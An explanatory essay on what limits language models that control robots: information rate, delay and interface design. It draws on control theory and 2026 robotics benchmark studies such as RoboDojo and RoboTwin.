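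Even so, a correction can need few bits. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum for an unstable system. If an error grows at rate λ when nobody corrects it, then keeping it bounded takes more than λ / ln 2 bits a second. For a pole one metre long, balanced on end with its weight at the top, λ is √(9.8/1), or about 3.1 per second, so the minimum is about 4.5 bits a second. One `move_eef` call every 10 seconds has three times that capacity. The pole would still fall, but because of delay rather than lack of capacity. A lean grows about 23-fold every second, so the next call would come much too late.

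### Enough bits, but no word for it

A channel can have plenty of capacity, meaning it can carry many different messages, and still be bad at describing movement. It lacks expressiveness if none of those messages would make the robot do what the planner has in mind.

Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a codebook that the speaker and the listener share. "Scissors" can be a short word because the listener already knows what scissors are. When two people repeatedly describe the same odd shape to each other, they shorten a long description of someone ice skating with both arms out to "the ice skater", because they have added an entry to their shared codebook. A robot's entries come from its training. The policy that picked up other objects when the planner's instruction was to pick up a screw received the instruction correctly, but it had no useful entry for "screw".

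Human languages have gaps like this too. English speakers usually describe a smell by naming its source. The Jahai, hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, have about a dozen abstract words for smells and use them as consistently as they use words for colours. An English speaker could send more bits by talking for longer without naming smells any better.

Text can include digits, so a language model could in principle type out any movement that a computer can record. Descriptions of movement in ordinary words are more limited. In *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025) sorted robot systems by what one part passes to the next, such as language, code, trajectories, goal images or latent codes (lists of numbers that a network learns to use internally). They expected verbal descriptions of individual motions to remain marginal because they express too little. But they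 considered written plans essential for breaking a task into parts and called code a powerful alternative, and a language model with tools can use both.

### A private code for the planner and the policy

If words describe movement poorly, engineers can train the planner and the policy to communicate in a learned code instead. Shentu, Wu and colleagues tried this in *From LLMs to Actions* (2024), when general models were much weaker than they are now. They argued that many human movements are hard to put into words, and gave the example of step-by-step instructions for a robot to dance to a song.

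The researchers started with LLaVA, an open model that reads images and text, and added one special token to its vocabulary. When the model produced this token, the system passed the network's internal numbers at that point to the policy as a code for the goal, in place of a written command. They trained the two parts together, so the code could come to represent whatever helped the policy move correctly. They also added a training term that kept the code close to a numerical summary of the written goal, which may have limited how far it could depart from words.

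The researchers tested the system on Language Table, where a robot pushes coloured blocks around a flat surface. For comparison, they had other language models write commands for the original policy. The latent code was better for sorting blocks into a corner by shape or colour than every written interface, including one that used GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model with vision. Other tasks required the robot to find the block nearest a corner and push it to another of the same shape or colour. The latent code had little advantage on these tasks once the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA to write commands in exactly the form the policy knew. Much of the written commands' original weakness therefore came from their wording, which the researchers could fix without giving the channel more capacity.

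The study's clearest numbers come from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm attempts five tasks in a row. With the latent code, the average number of tasks completed rose from 1.42 to 1.78, and the share of runs that completed all five rose from 6.1% to 9.9%. However, the baseline was a policy that read the instructions through its own text encoder, without a language model as planner, and it handled unfamiliar wording poorly. GPT-4 had reworded the test instructions, so the gain may have come from LLaVA's better reading of them rather than from the latent code.

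Shentu and colleagues also found that updating the language model's output only once every 40 steps didn't hurt performance on the Language Table sorting tasks. The policy evidently didn't need constant updates, whatever form they took.

### Words or pictures

A planner can also send pictures of how the scene should look. In *Dream What I Can*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted a video-generating model to produce a short series of these pictures for later points in the task. A small learned policy then moves the robot, using the pictures as goals. Their system, DreamCan, trains the planner on moments selected from videos of robots at work, favouring those that advance the task and that a robot can easily reach from the previous one.

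The researchers used Push-T, a simpler simulated version of the T-block task, to explain why words fall short. An instruction such as "push the T from left to right" leaves open where to touch the block, which way to push, and what positions it should pass through. They compared several kinds of plan, using the same design for the low-level policy each time:

| What the planner sends | Success on Push-T | Success on LIBERO-Long |
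|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the policy works alone) | 58% | 79.2% |
| A plan in words | 62% | 75.6% |
| Every frame of an imagined video | 70% | 84.0% |
| A few evenly spaced images | 72% | 82.4% |
| A few chosen images (DreamCan) | 86% | 91.2% |

The Push-T figures come from 50 episodes each. Plans in words beat no plan by only two episodes, which could easily be luck, and evenly spaced images beat words by five, which could also be luck. The chosen images beat words by 12, which is harder to attribute to luck. But seven of those 12 are their lead over evenly spaced images, so that part comes from choosing better moments to show rather than from using images instead of words. The paper describes language planning as worse than no planner, but that was true only on LIBERO-Long.

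On three Language Table tasks, DreamCan also produced valid plans more often than an earlier language-based planner. Its rate was 86% against 56% for arranging blocks in a line, 100% against 78% for grouping blocks by region, and 52% against 15% for forming a set shape. A plan counted as valid if the imagined sequence ended correctly without blocks vanishing or jumping. No robot had to carry it out. A typical instruction from the earlier planner was to put a green star "towards" a green circle, which doesn't specify where the star should end up.

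The plans in words fell short because they lacked the right content in a form that the policy could use, not because they were smaller than pictures. A colour image of 320 by 240 pixels, the size DreamCan's developers used for Language Table, holds 1.8 million bits in raw form, but nearly all of that repeats what the robot's camera already shows. In Push-T, only five numbers change from one moment to another, and they give the block's position and angle and the pusher's position. At 10 bits each, they take about 50 bits, which is roughly what a 50-character sentence carries. A sentence can therefore be vague even when it carries as many bits as an exact target.

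Gao and colleagues did not test a planner that sends those five numbers. The closest result is GPT-6 Astra's 60% on RoboDojo's `push_T`, where the model gave coordinates for the hand without help from a learned policy. The robots and simulators differ, so that score can't be compared with the 62% for plans in words. Still, it shows that text can convey the information a pushing task needs when the interface accepts numbers.

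Coordinates describe a rigid block better than cloth or cardboard, which can bend in countless ways. If a poor vocabulary does hold language models back, the problem should show up first with materials like these. A model can sometimes get around it by specifying where the hands should go instead of what shape the material should take, and GPT-6 Astra earned its partial credit for folding clothes this way. In DreamCan's tests, a real two-armed robot had to fold a flat piece of cardboard into a box. The policy alone succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts, and with chosen images it succeeded in 8. The tests didn't include plans in words or coordinates for the box, so it is still unknown how much of that gain depends on pictures.

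## Is delay the real limit?

The balanced pole would fall because a slow model's commands arrive too late, not because they carry too few bits. The mathematics that gives how many bits are needed also gives how quickly they must arrive, so it can be used to work out which tasks a slow model can do.

### One bit every 0.22 seconds

Control theorists proved several versions of the data-rate theorem. Tatikonda and Mitter proved one of the more general ones, and Nair and Evans extended it to systems with random disturbances, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) recounts. When several errors grow at once, at rates λ1, λ2 and so on, the rates add up, and to keep the errors bounded a controller needs more than

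(λ1 + λ2 + ...) / ln 2 bits a second

*The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof of the minimum bit rate needed to contain a single growing error. Suppose the controller knows only that the pole's lean is somewhere within a certain range. After t seconds without a message, that range is e^(λt) times as wide. From a message of b bits, the controller can at best learn which of 2^b equal parts of the range contains the true lean. To stop the range from widening, 2^b must be at least e^(λt), so b/t must be at least λ / ln 2.

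At the one-metre pole's growth rate of 3.13 per second, the range doubles every 0.22 seconds. One bit, which picks the left or right half of the range, undoes one doubling, so the controller needs at least about 4.5 bits a second. By this count, someone could keep the pole up by calling out "left" or "right" five times a second, which is well within the information rate of speech. To halve the lean every second instead of only containing it, the controller needs one more bit a second.

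When a message arrives can also carry information. Suppose a sensor stays silent until the controller's estimate is wrong by a preset amount. The message's arrival then reveals the size of the error, and the message needs only one bit to give the error's direction. Khojasteh and colleagues show that if messages arrive instantly, this works with arbitrarily few bits a second. As the delay grows, the timing becomes less informative. Once the delay reaches ln 2 / λ, which is 0.22 seconds for the pole, the advantage is gone, and with longer delays the sensor has to send more bits than the theorem's minimum.

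### How long the pole can wait

The simplest way to balance a pole is to push harder the further it leans and the faster it is falling. Engineers call this position-and-speed feedback. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give the longest delay it can tolerate:

longest delay = T / (π√2)

where T is the time the same pole would take to swing back and forth once if it hung downwards. For the one-metre pole, T is 2 seconds and the limit is 0.45 seconds. A uniform stick of the same length falls faster because its weight is spread along it, so its limit is 0.37 seconds. With a longer delay, no choice of how hard to push will keep the pole up, because each push answers a lean that has since changed too much.

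The formula can also be rearranged to give the shortest uniform stick that someone with a given delay can balance, a length that increases with the square of the delay. Kovacs and colleagues tested this with 27 people, who used a mouse to balance a simulated stick on a screen while the software added delay in steps of 50 milliseconds. The shortest stick people could balance did increase with the square of the delay, but it was longer than the theoretical minimum, which assumes perfect senses and perfectly measured pushes. At a delay of about 0.3 seconds, allowing for a 10% error in how strongly the person responds to the lean raises the theoretical minimum from about 0.7 m to about 1.7 m.

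A controller can do better by predicting. If it has a model of the pole's physics and a record of its own recent pushes, it can calculate where the pole will be when the next push takes effect. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) models human balancing both with simple delayed feedback and with prediction that compensates for the delay. A language model could presumably write the prediction formula. Prediction would work at any delay if the measurement and the model of the pole were perfect and there were no draughts.

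But small measurement errors grow while the controller waits. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, proved that in the worst case the controller amplifies measurement noise by at least

e^(delay × growth rate)

This holds for every controller of the standard linear model of the pole, including one that predicts. For a person, whose delay is estimated at about 0.3 seconds, the factor is 2.6. It rises to about 525 at 2 seconds and about 6 million at 5 seconds. To keep the tip within 10 cm of where it should be, a controller with a 2-second delay would have to measure the tip's position to within about 0.2 mm. With a 5-second delay, it would have to measure to within about 16 nanometres, a small fraction of the wavelength of visible light. Any draught during the delay makes the task harder, because the controller hasn't yet detected its effect.

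The formula contains only the delay and the growth rate, so a cleverer language model with the same delay has the same limit. This makes it a strict ceiling, at least for a model that has to make each correction itself. The calculation assumes that the controller watches the tip of the pole. If it watches the middle instead, for example because the camera is badly placed, the minimum amplification is nearly six times as large, the same increase that another half second of delay would cause.

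Most objects don't behave like an upright pole. When a robot reaches for a pair of scissors on a table, an error in the hand's position stays the same size until the next command, so the error's growth rate is zero. A slow model can take as long as it needs between commands, though this makes the robot slow. The effect of a delay depends on how much an error grows during it, so a 10-second delay can be harmless for one task and make another impossible.

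### How slow the models are

The most detailed general timings come from July 2026, when Berman and colleagues logged how long each model call took. Without extended reasoning, most calls took 2 to 8 seconds with text alone and 5 to 15 seconds with one or two images. Calls at high reasoning settings occasionally took up to three minutes, though the extra reasoning made little difference to most results.

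The table applies the formulas above to these times. It counts only the call time as delay, which understates the total because the robot also needs time to move.

| Delay | Typical of | Growth of an error in the one-metre pole | Shortest uniform stick that simple feedback can balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | A fast pass through a learned policy | 1.2 times | 2 cm |
| 0.3 s | A person watching the stick (Leong and Doyle) | 2.6 times | 66 cm |
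| 2 s | A quick call with text only (Berman and colleagues) | 525 times | 29 m |
| 5 s | A quick call with images (Berman and colleagues) | 6 million times | 184 m |
| 15 s | A slow call with images (Berman and colleagues) | 2.5 × 10^20 times | 1.7 km |

The larger growth figures show that waiting is hopeless, because a real pole would hit the floor before reaching them.

Legged robots require even faster decisions if the model sets the joint torques itself. Real-time control at 83 Hz leaves 12 milliseconds for each decision. The models that Berman and colleagues tested were 200 to 400 times too slow, so their speed would have to double about eight times. For pole balancing, a model that takes 5 seconds per call would have to double its speed about four times to match a person's 0.3 seconds.

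The researchers therefore paused the simulator during each call, which removed the delay and left everything else the same. The results suggest that delay isn't the only problem. Even with unlimited time for each decision, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, so faster computers alone wouldn't have helped with that.

The team didn't pause the simulator for the robot arm, because an arm bolted to a table won't fall over during a delay. The models completed at most 5.5% of the arm tasks under direct control. Delay is a poor explanation for those failures too, because most of the objects would have stayed put while the model was thinking. Poor aim and poor judgement of distance are more likely causes, and a newer model might improve on both without being any faster.

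More recent experiments show how much time the delay adds when models succeed. In October 2026, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reported that a standard RoboDojo episode allows 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, depending on the task, while GPT-6 Astra's computation averaged 55 minutes. On a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, computation took up about 90% of each run, and a single manipulation trial took over an hour. If the model made the same choices instantly, that hour would shrink to about six minutes. Reducing it further would require faster or fewer movements.

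On a physical robot, even a task with no obvious deadline can have a time limit. In the same study, both runs of a flower-collecting task ended because the wheeled robot's torso overheated.

In another experiment, the researchers let a simulated kitchen keep running while the model thought. GPT-6 Astra was frying an egg and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds, and the burner went off about 90 seconds after the egg had set, by which time the egg had charred. Gao and colleagues describe the general problem that a target can be right when the system chooses it but out of date by the time the robot acts on it.

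These times can change. Berman and colleagues expect models to keep getting faster, and a developer can often get quicker answers now by using a smaller model or less reasoning. But the most capable setting is often not the fastest. If better models do more reasoning, the delay could grow even as the computers speed up.

### A fast layer under a slow one

People can balance poles and ride bicycles even though their nerves are slow by engineering standards. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, explain this as a division of labour between thick and thin nerve fibres. A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick fibres, which are fast, or many thin ones, which are slower but together carry more information.

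Eye movements are an example anyone can try. If you hold your head still and wave a hand in front of your face, the hand starts to blur at one or two waves a second. If you hold the hand still and shake your head instead, the hand stays sharp until around 20 shakes a second. The same muscles move the eyes both times. When the hand moves, the brain has to follow it by sight, with a delay of about 100 milliseconds. When the head moves, a reflex from the inner ear turns the eyes the other way within about 10 milliseconds. The inner ear's nerve has only about 20,000 fibres, compared with about a million in the optic nerve, but the reflex needs only a signal of how fast the head is turning.

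To study the effect of delay and bits separately, Nakahira and colleagues used a simple model of steering. At each time step, a disturbance pushes the rider off the trail by at most one unit, and the rider corrects. The largest error is then at least

max(0, T) + 1 / (2^R − 1)

where T is the delay in time steps and R is the number of bits the controller gets per step. With a delay of 10 steps and 1 bit per step, the error can reach 11 units. Raising the rate to 7 bits reduces this only to 10.008, while cutting the delay to one step, still with 1 bit, reduces it to 2. A few bits are enough to make the second term negligible, and after that only less delay helps.

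T is the delay minus any advance warning. A cyclist who sees a bend early enough can start planning before reaching it, so T is zero or negative and the delay does no harm. An unseen bump gives no warning, so T is the full delay.

This is why two layers can do better than one. Suppose the unseen bumps are a tenth the size of the bends. A slow controller that gets 5 bits per step and has a 10-step delay, but detects the bends in time, has a worst error of about 1.04 units, nearly all of it from the bumps. Adding a crude reflex that handles the bumps with one bit per step and a one-step delay cuts the worst error to about 0.23 units, less than a quarter of what it was.

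The researchers tested the idea on four people, who used a steering wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen while a motor sometimes jolted the wheel. When people faced both bends and jolts, their error was roughly the sum of their errors with each alone, as the model predicts if separate layers handle them. This is modest evidence, because there were only four participants and the match from moment to moment was loose, with a correlation of 0.57.

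The formula also leaves out unstable systems, such as a falling pole, where errors multiply rather than add up as they do in the steering model. Layering helps there for a somewhat different reason. Once a fast controller keeps the pole upright, small leans shrink without the language model's help, and the model only has to choose where the pole should go. Its messages can then be seconds late without the pole falling. The fast controller changes how quickly errors grow without shortening the language model's delay.

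The G1 humanoid worked this way. GPT-6 Astra chose where it went by telling it how fast to walk and turn, while the manufacturer's software moved the legs and kept it balanced. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that all three walking trials succeeded, even though the model would have been far too slow to keep the robot upright itself. The trials are good evidence that a slow model can run a fast robot, but we learn little from them about whether the model could ever balance one itself.

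The difference in speed between layers is also much larger in robots with language models than in people. In the eye movement example, sight is about ten times slower than the reflex. A 5-second model call takes 5,000 times as long as one update of a joint servo that updates every millisecond. The slow layer therefore needs far more warning. A robot walking at one metre a second covers 5 to 15 metres during one ordinary call with images. The model can plan a route around a sofa that far ahead, but if a child steps out of a doorway two metres away, the faster software has to stop the robot without waiting for the model.

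According to Gao and colleagues, slow planning and rapid correction of contact can coexist as long as the two layers' outputs stay consistent. If a reflex moves the hand away from a hot pan while the model is still computing its next command, that command may send the hand straight back. The fast layer has to decide when new observations should cancel an old plan, because the model can't do so while it is computing.

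### Surprises that nobody prepared for

A slow model with a fast layer under it can still fail if something happens without enough warning, needs a response before the model can answer, and requires a skill the fast layer doesn't have. If any of these conditions is missing, the system can usually work around the delay.

The model could have avoided charring the egg by estimating the cooking time and setting a timer to turn off the burner. Many other household jobs also have deadlines that are known in advance. In these cases, delay is mostly a planning problem, which a better model could solve without being faster.

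A glass can slip without any such warning. It falls 10 cm in 0.14 seconds, too quickly for even a person relying on sight to react. But slipping is a familiar kind of accident, so a program can tighten the grip when the glass slips without having to predict when that will happen. Many other surprises are also of a familiar type, even though their timing is unpredictable.

Bathing a struggling dog is much harder. The dog can twist, shake or pull away in a fraction of a second, its wet fur changes the grip, and squeezing harder may hurt it. The right response depends on what the dog is doing and how it feels in the hands, so a simple rule like "tighten the grip" isn't enough. A learned policy might manage it with enough suitable training. Without one, a language model would always be responding to what the dog did several seconds ago, and so would a much more intelligent model with the same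 delay.

Nakahira and colleagues describe a trade-off in which higher layers of control tend to be more flexible but slower than lower ones. People get around this by practising. A beginner throwing a ball thinks about when to let go, while a skilled thrower leaves the timing to fast control of the fingers, which frees the slower layers for other things. A language model with tools can similarly write a new controller after a failure, or train a policy, as the coding agents in the ENPIRE experiments did. The fast layer can then respond the next time the same thing happens.

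A robot that drops a towel can pick it up, write a better grip and try again, but if it drops a baby or falls down the stairs, what it learns comes too late to prevent the first accident. People often react badly to a new kind of accident too, but some of their reflexes from earlier slips and stumbles carry over. Whether a robot's fast layer can have reflexes that general depends on its controllers and their training. A faster or cleverer language model would help only if it could build those reflexes before the accident.

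## What changes when only the connection is changed?

Calculations about bits and delay show which tasks a narrow or slow channel makes impossible, but not how much of a robot's clumsiness on ordinary tasks, such as hanging up a mug, comes from the channel. Four studies between June and November 2026 tested this by keeping the same language model, changing what it could send or receive, and comparing success rates. If the model's commands carry too little information, the model should do better when it can send more per call, and a better view of the scene should make little difference.

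### Changing what the model sends

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* compares the most connections on a single benchmark, RoboDojo. The researchers started from a baseline in which each call to GPT-6 Astra sets one new target for the robot's hand. They then changed the commands, let the model study demonstrations first, or added π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence that they had fine-tuned on RoboDojo.

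| Connection | Success | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| One hand target per call (baseline) | 15.6% | 2.56 |
| Joint angles instead of hand targets | 9.7% | 1.12 |
| Directions and distances instead of hand targets | 18.1% | 1.91 |
| Four hand targets per call | 11.4% | 0.44 |
| One to four hand targets, as the model chooses | 20.0% | 1.15 |
| Baseline, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.57 |
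| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| Model sets subgoals, π0.5 executes them unchecked | 5.8% | 0.39 |
| Model reviews π0.5's movements one at a time | 23.6% | 7.66 |
| Model reviews π0.5's movements four at a time | 25.8% | 2.80 |
| Review, after studying demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.34 |

The researchers price a million tokens at about $1. The token figures appear to be averages per attempt, so the average cost of an attempt would range from about 40 cents to $19.

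Two rows suggest that the problem isn't only how little information the commands can carry. The robot has two six-jointed arms with grippers, so joint angles and hand targets both take 14 numbers and can carry about the same amount of information. Yet success fell from 15.6% with hand targets to 9.7% with joint angles. To raise a hand by 5 cm, the model changes one number in a hand target, but with joint angles it has to work out how several joints must turn together, which is normally calculated using inverse kinematics.

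Sending four targets per call instead of one also lowered success, to 11.4%. The model had to commit to four movements before seeing the result of the first. When it could choose how many targets to send, success rose to 20.0%, using less than half the baseline's tokens. Presumably it sent several targets at a time while crossing open space and fewer near objects.

These figures come without margins of error, so a small gap such as 15.6% against 18.1% could be due to chance. Four targets per call is also far fewer than a VLA sends. Within this range, though, looking at the right moments mattered more than sending more targets.

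Smaller commands can even work better. On a real robot with many-jointed hands, GPT-6 Astra failed all three grasps it attempted without ready-made scripts. After a person wrote grasp scripts for it to call, it succeeded three times out of three, though three trials of each is a very small sample. Naming a script takes fewer bits than listing finger positions, but the script already specifies how the fingers should close.

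### Changing what the model sees

In Anthropic's experiments, Berman and colleagues changed the model's view of the scene but kept its commands the same. Under direct control, no model had completed more than 5.5% of the kitchen tasks in LIBERO (11 of 200 attempts). The researchers then added a pointer, a red X that the model can move around the gripper camera's image to look up which object is under it and how far away that object is. On a subset of ten tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 of 50 attempts). All the other models also improved considerably.

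The pointer gave the models only the distance to a place they had chosen, but this evidently helped them more than a depth map, which shows the distance to every point in the picture. The depth map made almost no difference, and neither did an overlay that labelled each object. Similarly, with walking robots, a line of text giving the robot's heading in degrees improved navigation in every configuration the team tested, while a depth overlay did not.

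Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, found that the form of the information also matters when a language model instructs a VLA. In their standard system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash writes short commands and a VLA carries them out on a simulated two-armed robot. They changed one part at a time and ran 1,000 trials for each type of task. These are the results for tasks with several steps:

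| What the planner receives | Success |
|---|---|
| Images | 38.8% |
| Images and a written description | 35.7% |
| Images and a description based on boxes drawn around the objects | 47.9% |
| Images and a description based on which objects are touching | 52.4% |

A language model had worked out the boxes from the same images, so they added no new information and must have helped by putting what was in the picture into a form the planner could use. The contact information, however, came from the simulator. It takes only a few bits to say that the gripper is touching the mug, but a camera often can't supply them, and a real robot would probably need touch sensors.

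A model can sometimes get a better view by moving a camera. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the task was to put a flower in a vase. The gripper held the stem from above, so its camera couldn't see the mouth of the vase, and a one-armed robot dropped the flower beside it. On a two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, then inserted the flower. The researchers note that people who steer robots by remote control rarely do this, because they can see the scene directly. A policy trained on their movements would have few examples of this.

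Berman and colleagues also tested more directly what is lost when a scene is described in words. They replaced each model's images with descriptions written by Gemini 3.1, the best of their models at answering questions about pictures. Older Claude models made more progress with the descriptions than with the images. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 made slightly less, and Gemini's progress fell by more than theirs.

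The older models gained partly because the descriptions came from Gemini, which reads images better than they do. Gemini's loss is more informative because the describer was at least as good at reading images as the model that received the text, so the loss probably came from turning the picture into words. This is the best evidence in the four studies that words leave out something a robot needs. But it concerns what the model receives, and current models can receive images. It also suggests that the better a model reads images, the more it loses when it gets only text.

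### Adding a learned policy

The biggest improvements came from connecting the language model to a learned policy, but a poor connection could cancel the benefit.

Berman and colleagues had a VLA called MolmoAct propose each movement, which the language model could accept, edit or replace. Every language model did far better this way than under direct control, but worse than MolmoAct working alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the best at direct control, fell behind the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it too often replaced proposals that would have worked.

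GPT-6 Astra had more success with a similar arrangement on RoboDojo. Alone, it succeeded 15.6% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 6.9% of the time, but together they reached 25.8% when the model reviewed four proposed movements at a time. The quality of the policy probably explains much of the difference. MolmoAct was already good at the LIBERO tasks, so most interference did harm, whereas π0.5 failed more than nine times in ten, so there was plenty to correct. Berman and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, several language models helped it succeed some of the time, and Mythos Preview helped most.

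When the language model gave π0.5 subgoals without checking its movements, success was 5.8%, about the same as for the policy alone. Having the model review the movements raised success by 20 points. The benefit came from having a second system look at a movement before the robot made it, not from much more information in the model's replies. Accepting a proposal takes about one bit, and in the Galbot Team's similar experiment, the model followed most of the proposals.

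The 54.2% result also depended on preparation. GPT-6 Astra first went through recorded demonstrations of the tasks and wrote notes, reference movements and helper programs. Preparation alone added 14 points to the baseline and reviewing alone added 10, but together they added almost 39. The demonstrations contain new information, so preparation changes more than the connection. The notes helped less on tasks that differed from the demonstrations.

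Hu and colleagues show when a planner is worth having at all. They compared a VLA working alone with a simple planning system and with one that combined the best choices from their other experiments:

| System | One movement | Several steps | Indirect instructions | Fruit placed by a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Simple planner and VLA | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
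| Best planner setup and VLA | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

A simple planner helped with longer tasks and with indirect instructions, such as putting the sourest fruit in the bowl, but added nothing when the robot had to make only one movement. In simulation, the best setup used the simulator's internal data to detect contact and check for success. The real robot had only its cameras for both, and it still put four times as many pieces of fruit on the right plates as the vision-language-action model (VLA) alone.

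The policy also has to follow the planner's instructions. When Hu and colleagues further trained a small VLA on demonstrations from the test environment, success on the longer tasks fell from 41.3% to 7.5%. They think the extra training made the policy worse at following instructions, even slight rewordings of familiar ones, so the same messages from the planner had the intended effect less often.

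Another experiment replaced the VLA with a script that carried out short commands almost perfectly. The full planning system then completed about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks. Removing parts of the system, such as the scene description or the memory, could reduce success to nearly zero. This drop is probably exaggerated, because the script did nothing unless it recognised certain verbs and nouns, while a learned policy would usually have tried something.

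Better planning doesn't necessarily make contact more precise. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) adds a planner that keeps a written record of the steps a robot has finished. In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a radio, press its button and put it back. In a run without the record, it skipped the button. With the record, the planner got the order right, but the robot pressed the button successfully in only 10% of trials, up from none. The experiments were small, so that gain is uncertain.

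### Knowing when to hand over

Fang and colleagues think many of these systems fail at the moment when the language model hands control to the policy. A policy can complete a command only from certain starting situations. They call the set of such situations its handoff boundary:

B(π, u) = {o : P(o, u) ≥ 1 − ε}

Here o is what the robot observes at the start, u is the command, P(o, u) is the probability that policy π completes the command from there, and ε is the highest acceptable failure rate. If ε is 0.1, the boundary contains every situation from which the policy succeeds at least nine times in ten.

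Developers often train a policy on whole tasks, starting from the robot's initial pose. In the middle of a task, such a policy works from only a narrow range of states, which is hard to describe to a language model. Fang and colleagues saw this problem in Harness VLA, the strongest earlier system they tested. Its language model handed the whole task to the policy at the start of almost every episode. If the policy failed, the model moved the arm and tried the policy again, but by then the gripper was on average 8 cm from the nearest path in the policy's likely training data. Only 36.8% of episodes with such a retry succeeded, although these may also have been the harder ones.

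The researchers changed the policy and the instructions to the language model. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 2,699 short demonstrations (2.9 hours in total) of only the part of a task where the robot touches an object. The demonstrations began from many different positions near the object, which widened the boundary. They then told the language model, in its prompt, where to put the gripper before calling the policy and when to check the result.

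The systems were tested on the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, in scenes with unfamiliar textures, clutter and lighting. Every system that had a language model used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| System | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 40.0% |
| Language model that writes its own programs, no learned policy | 56.0% |
| Language model with ready-made vision and motion tools, no learned policy | 70.0% |
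| Harness VLA | 72.0% |
| Harness VLA with the handoff rules | 86.0% |
| Harness VLA with the retrained policy | 93.0% |
| Both changes | 98.4% |

The rules alone raised success by 14 points without changing either network's weights. The commands carried no more information than before. In one episode, the whole command was "Pick up the cup with the left arm", which is 33 characters, or about 33 bits at Shannon's rate for English. The policy could carry it out because the language model had already put the gripper in a good position. With both changes, 91% of first handoffs were within 4 cm of a training path, where the policy succeeded at least 82% of the time when tested alone. Beyond 6 cm, its success rate was 59%.

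The systems also differ in other ways. Harness VLA and its variants practised each task beforehand and kept notes. The two systems without a learned policy did neither, so their scores may understate what a language model can do with ordinary software. The simulator also reported to the new system's language model whether the task was complete. A real robot would need a person or a reliable success detector to judge this.

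The choice of tasks also matters. When Fang and colleagues moved on to RoboDojo, they left out its precision and long-horizon tasks because training a policy for them rarely succeeds. A ceiling seems most likely on precision tasks, and better handoffs can't help much if there is no situation from which the policy reliably succeeds.

### How much the language model still matters

Fang and colleagues also swapped the language model while keeping the policy and the handoff rules fixed. On 30 of the RoboTwin tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 98.7% of attempts, compared with 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 83.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Two Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, succeeded in 73.3% and 67.7%. Switching Opus 5.5 to its low reasoning setting reduced its success rate to 80.3%.

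A better language model therefore made a difference of up to 31 points, even though every model used the same commands. Some of that difference may reflect familiarity. The researchers say they didn't tune the prompt to any model, but they used Opus 5.5 in their main experiments, and each model had to write its own notes during practice.

Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear benefit from larger models. On tasks with several steps, the smallest of three Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in 58.2% of trials, the middle one in 52.4% and the largest in 53.1%, with reasoning switched on. These differences are probably not meaningful, because one of the paper's tables lists 58.2% for the same setup that the others list at 52.4%. In a second set of tests, with Alibaba's Qwen models, an eightfold increase in size made no clear difference either. The smallest model succeeded in 76.0% of trials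 and the largest in 73.3%, with a standard error of about 3.6 points.

The two studies gave their language models different amounts of work. Hu and colleagues' planner only had to choose the next short command, such as picking up the banana, and a small model can do that. Fang and colleagues' language model also had to find objects, aim the gripper, carry things and notice mistakes. The quality of the language model should matter more when the interface leaves it more to do.

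Hu and colleagues' result resembles a plateau, but only for the setup they tested. A larger VLA raised success on the longer tasks from 41.3% to 52.4%, and changing what the planner could see helped too. A language model can also improve without getting larger. Switching on reasoning raised the smallest Gemini model's score on indirect instructions from 58.5% to 75.2%. All three Gemini models date from 2025, so a stronger model might do better with the same connection.

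### Bottleneck or unfinished engineering

These experiments could mean that the interface is what holds language models back. GPT-6 Astra scored from 5.8% to 54.2% on RoboDojo depending on how the researchers connected and prepared it, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored from 56.0% to 98.4% on RoboTwin. Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do as part of a larger robot system.

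The other reading is that engineers hadn't finished building the connection. A pointer, a compass reading and a set of handoff rules are modest additions that didn't require a new kind of AI or a replacement for text. There is no obvious reason to think engineers have run out of such improvements.

The success rates fit both readings, but the changes that worked help decide between them. The models did better when they got more useful information, chose when to look, or started a policy from a good position. None of the big gains came just from letting the language model send more bits, and the most successful system often used one short sentence to start a movement. This is strong evidence that the size of the commands was not the main obstacle on these tasks.

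The study by Hu and colleagues is weaker evidence about fast or delicate work. Its scenes were mostly still, which they list as a limitation, along with their assumption that delay doesn't matter. A slipping glass or a struggling dog would test the connection much more than a banana on a table.

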